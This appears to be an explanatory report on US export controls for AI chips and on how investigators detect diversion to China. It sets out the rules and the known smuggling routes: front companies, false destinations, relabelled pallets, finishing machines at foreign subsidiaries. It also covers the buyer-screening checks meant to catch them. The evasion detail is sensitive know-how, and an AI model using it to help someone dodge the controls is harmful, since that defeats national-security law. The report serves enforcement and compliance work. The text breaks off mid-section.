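# Detecting evasion of AI export controls: the work of intelligence, customs and licensing agencies

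## What AI export controls restrict and who enforces them

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the hardware behind advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly to keep it from China, and some allies control part of the same equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of the US controls. BIS said it widened the rules in 2023 because AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems, and because China wants the chips in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

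*Circumvention* means obtaining what an export control aims to deny, whether by breaking the law or by using a gap in it. *Diversion*, a narrower term, means moving controlled goods to a place or user other than the one the exporter declared or BIS licensed. To recognise either, an investigator has to know what the rules cover and what the seller was required to find out before shipping.

### What needs permission

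The best-known controls cover advanced chips and the servers that contain them. BIS ranks chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which anyone can calculate from the maker's specifications. TPP is twice the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion of these operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little over 15,800 (2 × 990 × 8). A table in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists a TPP of 15,832 for both the H100 and its successor, the H200, 36,000 for the later B200 and 54,000 for the B300.

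High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. BIS began controlling its export in December 2024, in the same rule that widened the restrictions on chip-making machines and their software, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese firms need this memory for processors of their own design, so the control affects them even when they don't use Nvidia chips. Chinese factories also struggle to make advanced chips without the machines, which come from a handful of suppliers, including Applied Materials in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

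Remote access, the newest subject of control, means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a data centre. For a long time, rules about shipping goods fitted remote access badly because the chips stay where they are and customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

### Licences, the Entity List and "knowledge"

A licence is BIS's permission for a specific transaction. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the end user (who finally holds or uses the goods) and the end use (what they do with them). BIS officials consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on applications, then approve, refuse or approve with conditions. Each rule also sets a starting point for their decision, such as a "presumption of denial", under which they normally refuse, or "case-by-case" review, which presumes no outcome.

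The Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports 143 additions in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. The list identifies parties by name and address, so for years a listed company could set up a subsidiary with a new name, and the subsidiary could buy what its parent could not. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed parties. About six weeks later, during trade talks with China, the government suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, after which it would return unless BIS acted again (Federal Register, 2025).

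US export law also applies to goods after they leave the country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a single foreign country. A dealer in Malaysia who sends a server full of Nvidia chips to China therefore needs an American licence, even if the server was never in the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends this authority to goods that factories abroad make with certain US technology, or with equipment derived from it. This rule covers Nvidia's chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that US jurisdiction over advanced computing items is still worldwide. But American agents have no police powers in Malaysia or Taiwan, so they can enforce much less than the law covers.

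Some licence requirements apply whatever the seller believes. For example, anyone shipping an H200 to Shanghai needs a licence. Other requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" that the goods will go to a forbidden user or use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who strongly suspects the truth cannot avoid the requirement by claiming to be unsure.

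Exporters do not protect themselves by avoiding questions. A red flag is a sign in a transaction that requires the exporter to make enquiries before going ahead. Under the rule of November 2026, if a foreign data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt. Because the standard depends on knowledge, investigators may have to show what was in the seller's files and inboxes at the time of sale, as well as where the chips went.

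### The rules since 2022

The first rule came out on 7 October 2022. One part covered advanced chips, the computers containing them and supercomputers, and the other covered chip-making equipment and the factories that use it. BIS consulted its technical advisory committees beforehand but invited public comments only when it issued the rule. It later justified this by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and parts.

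In October 2023 BIS rewrote the chip controls, with effect from 17 November. It simplified the performance tests and extended the chip restrictions from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries. It also began requiring a licence for sales to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company itself operates. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore need a licence. In December 2024 BIS issued a further rule on memory and machines, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

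The next version of the controls was the most ambitious. On 15 January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted the world into three tiers, with no licence requirement for the first, a presumption of approval for the second and a presumption of denial for the third, which included China. It also controlled the weights (learned numerical parameters) of some advanced closed models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply fully, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. BIS did not enforce it, though the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months.

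On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips below 21,000 total processing performance (TPP), and below a limit on memory speed, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. These limits include Nvidia's H200 but not its B200. The applicant must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers received. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips before export.

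The concession covers only shipments from the United States to users inside China and Macau. The presumption of denial remained for re-exports and for Chinese-owned firms in third countries. So a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where American officials could visit more easily. Few such chips are moving now. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Bloomberg, 4 December 2026).

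The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test, which covers Chinese-owned firms abroad, from one section of the regulations to another. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters were unsure whether the test still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that it did. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the licence requirement of November 2023 had applied throughout, wherever the subsidiary was. BIS added that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had, at least until further notice.

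On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". US agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in official correspondence, reports and websites, according to the text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Earlier regulations keep their wording. An "SI semiconductor" in a BIS document is an ordinary AI chip.

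The rule in force since 19 November 2026 is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It requires a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power) in total. Data centres already above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds a licence requirement for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, tightens the conditions under which foreign factories may make advanced chips for outside designers, and deletes the Diffusion Rule.

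The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of describing its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's advisers on security policy, in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule, and raises doubt about BIS's legal authority to do so. BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over rented computing, which suggests that officials thought they lacked that power. The bill has not become law, and a company facing a penalty under the new rule could well argue in court that BIS lacks the authority to enforce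 it.

Congress had passed no chip bill by 5 December 2026, separately or in the annual defence bill, though it was close to doing so. According to Eastland's report, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to put three measures into the defence package. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips of the B200's generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access, the Match Act would tighten limits on chip-making machines, and the Chip Security Act concerns the location of exported chips. Both chambers still had to pass the package. They have passed one every year for half a century, but individual measures can be dropped. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a measure giving American buyers priority for its chips.

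### Who does what

No single US agency handles a case from start to finish. BIS is unusual in that it has both the licensing files and its own investigators, but it depends on other agencies for cargo inspections, bank data, secret intelligence and criminal charges.

| Body | Main work on export controls | What it can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing officers | Review applications with other departments; set licence conditions | Refuse a licence, or attach conditions |
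| BIS enforcement agents | Investigate exporters; visit foreign buyers to confirm end user and end use | Search and arrest in the US; BIS also imposes civil penalties and can ban a firm from exporting |
| US Customs and Border Protection | Checks export declarations and outbound cargo | Detain or seize shipments |
| Homeland Security Investigations | Investigates smuggling networks | Search, arrest, seize |
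| FBI | Investigates cases with a foreign government or spy service behind them | Search, arrest, seize |
| Justice Department prosecutors | Decide whether to bring criminal charges | Prosecute, settle or decline |
| Treasury | Collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions; runs financial sanctions | Freeze assets; cut parties off from dollars |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect secret information abroad on buyers, middlemen and governments | None directly; they pass information to the others |

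BIS is expanding its enforcement staff and budget. Its budget for the 2026 fiscal year included an extra $44 million for export enforcement, and Miller & Chevalier report that it has asked for a further $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double the enforcement team.

Other countries divide the work differently. In Britain the Export Control Joint Unit handles licences, and the tax and customs authority, HMRC, investigates breaches. Germany has a similar split between its export office, BAFA, and the customs service. Singapore Customs does both jobs. Licences come from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry in Japan, the trade administration under the economics ministry in Taiwan, and the foreign ministry in the Netherlands, where ASML's machines come from. These bodies enforce their own countries' laws, so a shipment can be illegal under American rules but legal in the country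 it leaves.

### Crime, breach and lawful avoidance

Reports of "smuggled" or "banned" chips often run together three different situations, and the evidence necessary to establish each is different.

A criminal violation must be wilful, so prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies can be prosecuted too. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and admitted conduct that included 61 violations. It had sold to Central South CAD Center, a Chinese customer that BIS described as an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. Cadence's own lawyers spotted the link and worked to drop the customer, but exports to another associated entity went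 ahead afterwards. The combined penalties came to $140 million.

BIS can impose a civil penalty for an unintentional breach of the licensing rules, but if the licence requirement itself depends on knowledge, BIS must still establish that knowledge. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million to resolve BIS's allegations that it had re-exported chip-making machines without a licence. After a customer was added to the Entity List, the company had moved assembly and testing of some machines to South Korea. Its compliance staff concluded that these machines were Korean goods, using a test from import law that does not appear in the export rules. The penalty was twice the value of the transactions, the legal maximum.

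Whether a violation is treated as criminal depends partly on what prosecutors choose to do. The German engineering group Bosch paid about $36 million in June 2026 over sensors and software that went to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates, and BIS found that Bosch knew who the end users were. The Justice Department declined to pursue charges because the company had reported itself and cooperated, so the decision is poor evidence of whether anyone at Bosch acted wilfully.

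Lawful avoidance defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking it, and renting chips abroad is the main example. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent time on them. The National Law Review connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the top importers of AI chips, and notes that buyers had less reason to smuggle chips when they could get the same computing power within the law as BIS then enforced it.

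BIS now claims that some of this was illegal all along. It says the 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company bought the chips or was the main remote user, taking more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies in that position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and the older opinions give the firms a serious defence. On either reading, a Chinese company that rented a smaller share before November 2026 generally broke no US export rule. The new rule also leaves one large gap, because its text does not cover Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres inside the United States, where the chips have never been exported.

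## How restricted AI technology reaches forbidden users

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad never takes possession of them. If it wants the chips on its own premises, somebody has to buy them and move them across a border, and usually the buyer or the shipper lies to a seller, a freight company or a customs service. Most public knowledge of how this works comes from American criminal and civil cases. These cases are detailed but cover only the schemes that investigators found, so they probably leave out the most careful smugglers.

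The table lists the known routes. A single consignment may use several of them before it arrives.

| Route | Who takes part | Trace it leaves | Who is placed to see the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company in the exporting country | A small domestic firm, a foreign funder, a deceived supplier | Purchases that don't fit the firm's business; money arriving from abroad | The supplier; banks, and through them the Treasury; BIS |
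| False destination and onward shipment | An exporter, a nominal buyer in a third country, freight forwarders | End-user certificates; a second shipment out of the third country | BIS and US customs for the first leg; the third country's customs service for the second |
| Relabelled goods | Warehouse workers, a shell company named as exporter, a shipping firm | Vague descriptions and blank fields in export filings; labels for a brand nobody sells | US customs; warehouse and freight staff |
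| Foreign subsidiary | A manufacturer, its affiliate abroad, a listed customer | Internal emails; customer orders; licence applications for the same customer | BIS |
| Purchase by a state body | Officials, and middlemen who may not know whom they serve | Little in trade records; more in communications and funding | Intelligence agencies; FBI counterintelligence |

### Buying inside the United States

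A front company buys on behalf of a hidden party. If the front company is American, the first sale is domestic, so it needs no export licence and produces no export declaration.

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with using a Tampa company called Janford Realtor to buy Nvidia chips for China. Two of the defendants owned Janford, which had never handled a property transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). A third allegedly supplied chips through an electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors say 400 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100, reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement also stopped a shipment of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s.

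The alleged scheme left traces that customs officers don't normally examine. Banks handled more than $3.89 million in transfers from China to the conspirators. FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* reports that one of the owners also tried to rename the firm "Janford AI Solutions Realty". The new name would have made the purchases look less odd, but a property company that changes its name in this way also warrants inquiry.

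EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers the Tampa case and four other American prosecutions, with 14 defendants in total. By December 2026, the five cases had produced guilty pleas, some judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. The article still describes Janford's role as alleged.

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department made public in December 2025, involved domestic purchases on a larger scale. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. More than $50 million in transfers from China helped pay for them.

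Hsu initially agreed to buy over 7,000 chips from Lenovo's American business. The Wire China found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Lenovo called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances.

The $160 million is roughly the value of what Hsu ordered. He paid $53 million, and prosecutors estimate that chips worth about $50 million reached China, Covering Katy reported. A total compiled from press releases would therefore count this case at about three times the estimated value of the chips that reached China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for February 2026.

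### A false destination and a second shipment

Until November 2026, an American exporter could send advanced chips to most buyers in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence. Someone who wanted to supply chips to China could therefore name a customer in one of those countries, file a normal-looking export declaration, and have a freight forwarder (a company that arranges transport for others) send them on there.

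Prosecutors say Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer, a dealer near Los Angeles, smuggled servers for much of 2023 and 2024. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on three counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) values the servers at more than $300 million.

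In one order, Lui allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, and a packing list gave their destination as Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. If so, a Malaysian official had evidence of the diversion before American prosecutors brought charges. At that price per server, the $300 million in the headline would buy a little over a thousand servers.

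Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million in the first ten months of 2024, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Exporters normally pay shippers, so a bank could have noticed that the money was flowing the wrong way. Lui has not been convicted. The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment, and the court docket listed no lawyer for him when prosecutors asked the judge to hold him without bail, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

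The same route can fail at the point of sale. In October 2023 a man claiming to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, from a Californian manufacturer and signed certifications that they were not for China. He had paid over $20 million by January 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). The chip maker could not verify a genuine end user in Thailand, and the order did not proceed. A second attempt through another Thai company also failed. Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026.

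In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reported.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close the route. It singles out Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. BIS will now see many buyers before the goods leave. But smugglers can name other countries, and the papers in Operation Gatekeeper already named Canada, Australia, Germany and Taiwan, none of which is on the new list.

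### New labels in a New Jersey warehouse

The Gatekeeper evidence on relabelling comes mainly from a BIS special agent's sworn statement against Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing information technology company. Fox (2025) alleged in *Criminal Complaint* that a Hong Kong logistics firm and an affiliated company in Shenzhen obtained Nvidia chips through "straw purchasers", buyers who act in their own name for somebody else. The chips then allegedly went to warehouses around New York, where workers disguised them for export.

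The warehouse operator's orders listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets but not their contents. A representative of the operator had seen Nvidia's name on the contents and taken photographs. On 10 May 2025 the representative told agents that 14 pallets were waiting in New Jersey and 26 more were on their way. Two days later an undercover agent watched two men cover the Nvidia labels with labels for a brand called SANDKYAN. Agents found no sign that the brand existed. One of the men said in Mandarin that the relabeling was for "export purposes". The new labels on the boxes read "Adapter Group", made in Taiwan.

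BIS took the goods away. The owners thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered him $1 million to return them if their own people could inspect the chips first. Yuan allegedly supplied six inspectors, at least four of them his company's employees, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The inspectors counted the boxes on 27 May, and the money arrived. When three lorries came for the cargo the next morning, BIS agents formally detained it. The cargo, which they valued at about $30.3 million, included 91 boards that each held eight H200s.

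Customs had held evidence of the trade for two months. From 12 March a New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for "adapter" goods, marked "no license required" and bound for an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It left the export classification number blank. The declared exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it, and agents found no valid bank account for it. But Fox's account suggests that agents searched these filings only after they had seen the warehouse. Vague descriptions of computer parts are common, so the filings' wording probably would not have started the case by itself.

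The alleged conspirators seem to have worried most about financial records. After the detention, they drafted a cover story in which Yuan's company would appear as the customer. In their notes, they warned that a second Colorado firm was a shell that "cannot stand up to in-depth scrutiny by BIS", and proposed building it a simple website. They also feared that BIS would retrieve a Singapore company's records from SWIFT, the network banks use for international payment messages.

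An employee of Yuan's company tipped off BIS that another consignment, 85 A100 chips worth about $663,000, was in its Virginia office. The employee removed the Nvidia labels as instructed and handed over the chips. Agents followed them to a warehouse that said it handled only imports, where the papers named a German company as the buyer. One of the alleged conspirators had registered that company at the German consulate in China, using a Chinese passport. Within days of the agents' visit, the papers had changed to describe the chips as "contactors controller" bound for Taipei, and BIS stopped the shipment.

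Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted, and Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman whose workers allegedly did the relabelling, faces up to ten. Both pleaded not guilty and were awaiting a jury trial in March 2026, according to The Wire China. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump signalled that approved Chinese customers would be able to buy the H200, one of the chips involved, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

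### Machines finished at a foreign subsidiary

Applied Materials' $252 million settlement, described earlier, concerned ion implanters sold to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chip maker, which is partly state-owned. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied Materials used no false labels or front company for these sales.

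The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how the company routed machines for SMIC through South Korea. In spring 2020, before any restriction on SMIC, the company's trade staff began planning a "dual-build" process. The plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build a machine, then ship it with all the remaining parts to a South Korean subsidiary, which would finish it, test it and send it to China. The last unlicensed direct shipment left Gloucester on 21 September. On 25 September BIS informed the company by letter that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with certain goods, and the next day a manager told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December. It counted 54 illegal re-exports and two attempted ones between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about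 $126 million.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the regulations. Between 2020 and 2022 the company applied for more than 100 licences to supply SMIC, which gives that explanation some support, since a company hiding its sales would be unlikely to seek licences for them. But the applications also show that its staff knew SMIC was restricted, and some were for direct shipments of the same kind of machine from Gloucester. According to Kharon (2026), the company feared that waiting for licences could put $1 billion a year of business at risk.

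Supply Chain Dive reported that BIS rejected the legal theory because production began in Massachusetts and the parts went to Korea solely to make machines for SMIC. The company settled the case, admitted the conduct and agreed to audits of its compliance programme. The employees responsible no longer work there.

This route leaves many records, but most of them are inside the company. From outside, BIS could have compared the licence applications with export filings for half-built machines going to a Korean plant that had mainly done refurbishment. Smaller cases are harder to spot. Kharon reports that BIS fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million in January 2026 over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with SMIC. Distributors in China had transferred goods under American jurisdiction to a customer there, so no border agency could check the transfer.

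### Who does the buying

Commercial brokers appear in all the chip cases. They tend to own small firms with trading accounts and know something about the hardware, and they are the people American agents can most easily arrest. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor for the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiracy in a scheme that prosecutors value at about $2.5 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors say he also helped stage dummy servers for inspectors. A Super Micro co-founder has also been charged and denies the charges.

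Data-centre firms make better cover because they have an obvious reason to buy servers and somewhere to put them. This is presumably why the alleged Gatekeeper conspirators wanted to present Yuan's company, which provides data-centre services, as their customer. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips and rents computing power to Chinese companies, is under American investigation for smuggling.

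AI companies appear mainly as suspected end users, far removed from the export paperwork. Some of the Super Micro servers reportedly went through a Thai company to the Chinese internet group Alibaba, which denies receiving them (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Universities can also be hidden end users. In the Cadence case, the customer was an alias for a Chinese military university.

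Established criminal syndicates rarely appear in these cases. The alleged Gatekeeper group sometimes behaved like one. When BIS detained the goods, a member told the others to dissolve the chat group and delete everyone. But the people involved had day jobs in logistics and information technology, so an investigator looking for known gangsters would probably miss them.

Punishments vary widely. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026). The statutory maximum is 20 years.

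### State bodies and the Ministry of State Security

A claim that the Chinese government bought restricted technology can mean several things. SMIC, which has state shareholders, ordered machines openly under its own name. In the Earthmade case, an FBI official said that Lui allegedly sold "the Chinese government" hundreds of millions of dollars of technology, but did not say which part of the government. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the government was the buyer, because sending these servers to anyone in China without a licence is an offence. Indictments tend to include general passages about China's military ambitions. Fortune (2025) quotes one from the Tampa case about the military's interest in chips for weapons design, but this is not evidence that the military received Janford's chips.

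A more serious allegation appeared in the New York Times in November 2026. According to *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, by Buckley and Barnes, China's main civilian spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, has for at least two years run a secret campaign to get advanced chips. Anonymous current and former security officials from the United States, Europe and Asian governments outside China say that the minister, Chen Yixin, set up a team that reports directly to him. They say the team helps Chinese companies acquire chips and smuggle them in, and collects intelligence on the industry's supply chains.

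The number of governments involved makes the story more credible, although they may be repeating one another's intelligence. Chen's published writing is ambiguous evidence for it. In April he urged his officers to "deepen the struggle against blockades" and to tackle technologies that China cannot obtain by "asking, buying or pleading". This shows that the ministry treats the controls as its business. But China has to make the technologies it cannot buy, so the second phrase fits a programme of domestic development at least as well as a smuggling operation.

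The account describes a team and its assignment but does not trace a particular consignment of chips to that team. China has called the espionage claims "pure fabrication", but the article presents this as a response to American allegations that the businesswoman behind Megaspeed spied on Nvidia's chief executive, not as a detailed answer about chip purchases. The newspaper's earlier investigation of companies around her found largely indirect links to defence contractors and did not establish that China's military had used their computing power, according to DNA India's *Did China's spy agency run a 2-year campaign to smuggle Nvidia chips?*.

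Court records can't easily settle whether the ministry helps organise chip imports. Alex Joske, a consultant who studies the Chinese security services, told Buckley and Barnes that the ministry is comfortable using business covers and running people who don't know that they work for it. A broker like Hsu could therefore serve the ministry without anything in his files to show it. But commercial demand is enough to explain every prosecution described here, because Chinese firms want these chips badly enough to pay brokers without any help from spies. The ministry's interest in chips is well supported. Its part in organising imports is plausible, but the only public evidence for it so far is the word of unnamed officials.

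## Screening buyers and licence applications before shipment

A company selling chips to a front company has the first and easiest chance to stop a diversion, because the chips are still in its warehouse. US export law leaves most of the screening to sellers, and BIS's licensing officers examine only the transactions that need a licence.

### The seller's checks

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* gives general advice on how firms should act when a licence requirement depends on what they know. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds advice on AI chips, listing eleven red flags and seven recommended checks. The advice doesn't change the regulations, but a seller who ignored it would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

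The seller first establishes who the buyer is. BIS suggests asking for a name, address, line of business and website, and for a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. A home address, a virtual office or a phone number from the wrong country needs explaining. So does a website whose English version differs suspiciously from the one in another language. The seller should also check the date of incorporation, because smugglers sometimes set up a company in response to a new control. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two people with using a Californian company, ALX Solutions, to send chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for those chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

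Because of the 2023 headquarters test, the seller must also find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is based. BIS treats a refusal to answer as a red flag. Some sellers search company registers by hand. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted firms. They rate such checks as moderately effective but note that the checks can't show what a buyer does with the goods after the sale.

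The seller then compares the order with the buyer's business. Janford Realtor, the Tampa property firm, should have failed this check. A freight forwarder should also fail if the papers name it as the final user. Buyers who rent out computing power should confirm that their own customers are not Chinese. BIS advises sellers supplying a data centre to get a written statement that the site has enough power, cooling and space, and preferably to visit it or send an independent auditor. Sites of 10 megawatts or more merit extra scrutiny.

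Screeners can also compare payments with shipping papers. Prosecutors say ALX received about $1 million from a company in China that the papers did not list as a recipient.

If a seller asks a buyer about a red flag and gets convincing answers, it can ship. If the answers aren't convincing, it should ask BIS for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence, and if it knows that a violation is about to happen, it must not go ahead. An exporter generally has no duty to report a customer it has turned away, unlike a bank that spots a suspicious payment, so a refused buyer can try another supplier or return to the same one under a new name. The men accused over the 750 servers supposedly bound for Thailand allegedly returned under a new name. Nvidia counts that case as a success, and a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026)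 that its diligence has "led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers".

### What licensing officers can add

A licence application gives BIS the same facts the seller has, but BIS has better records to check them against. It can compare the buyer with earlier applications and with the electronic declarations that exporters file before shipment. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS, US customs and the Census Bureau can all see these declarations, but companies can't see one another's. If a small firm in Bangkok orders the same number of servers from each of four manufacturers, each manufacturer sees a quarter of the total, and only an official can add up the orders.

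BIS also created an Information Triage Unit to gather what US agencies know about the foreign parties to a licence application, including classified intelligence. Its analysts assess whether the parties are genuine and advise the officials who decide on the application. The exporter doesn't see the intelligence, so BIS may refuse a buyer who looked respectable to the seller. The unit is much less useful against a new shell company, because no agency is likely to know anything about it.

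If the files leave doubts about a buyer, BIS can order a pre-licence check. An export control officer stationed abroad, or another embassy official, visits the buyer to confirm that it exists, knows about the order and could plausibly use the goods. BIS can draw on the result when the same party appears in a later application. Morrison Foerster reports that ALX, for instance, failed an end-use check in Singapore. A satisfactory visit is weaker evidence than a failed one, because the buyer can send the goods elsewhere after they arrive.

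This screening doesn't help when nobody applies for a licence, as with the domestic purchases by Janford and Hsu. The US government planned or considered controls on chip shipments to Thailand three times without adopting them, according to Bloomberg, so licensing officers had no routine opportunity to question Thailand's largest known suspect purchase.

### Electricity and the OBON orders

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OBON Corp. of Bangkok was the unnamed "Company-1" in the indictment over Super Micro servers, and that it bought $2.5 billion worth of them. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of anything, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment.

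OBON would probably have passed the simpler checks. It registered in June 2018, more than four years before the first chip controls, and its stated business was importing, exporting and wholesaling computers and parts, Thairath reports. MGR Online's *Siam.AI Cloud คือใคร?* reports that a Thai MP identified OBON's owners as relatives of the founder of Siam AI, a Thai cloud company. If so, a search for a Chinese parent company would have led to a Thai family. Siam AI denies any part in smuggling, and its founder says he left OBON when he started Siam AI.

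The size of the orders was much harder to explain. OBON had registered capital of 100 million baht, about $3 million, and had announced one small data centre in Bangkok. Any seller could have calculated whether the company could use the servers itself.

In the cases described earlier, servers were priced at about $281,000 each with H100 chips in the Earthmade order and about $227,000 each in the abandoned Thai order for 750. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts and the B200 version at about 14.3. The B200 price in the table and the extra 30% of power for cooling and other equipment are illustrative assumptions.

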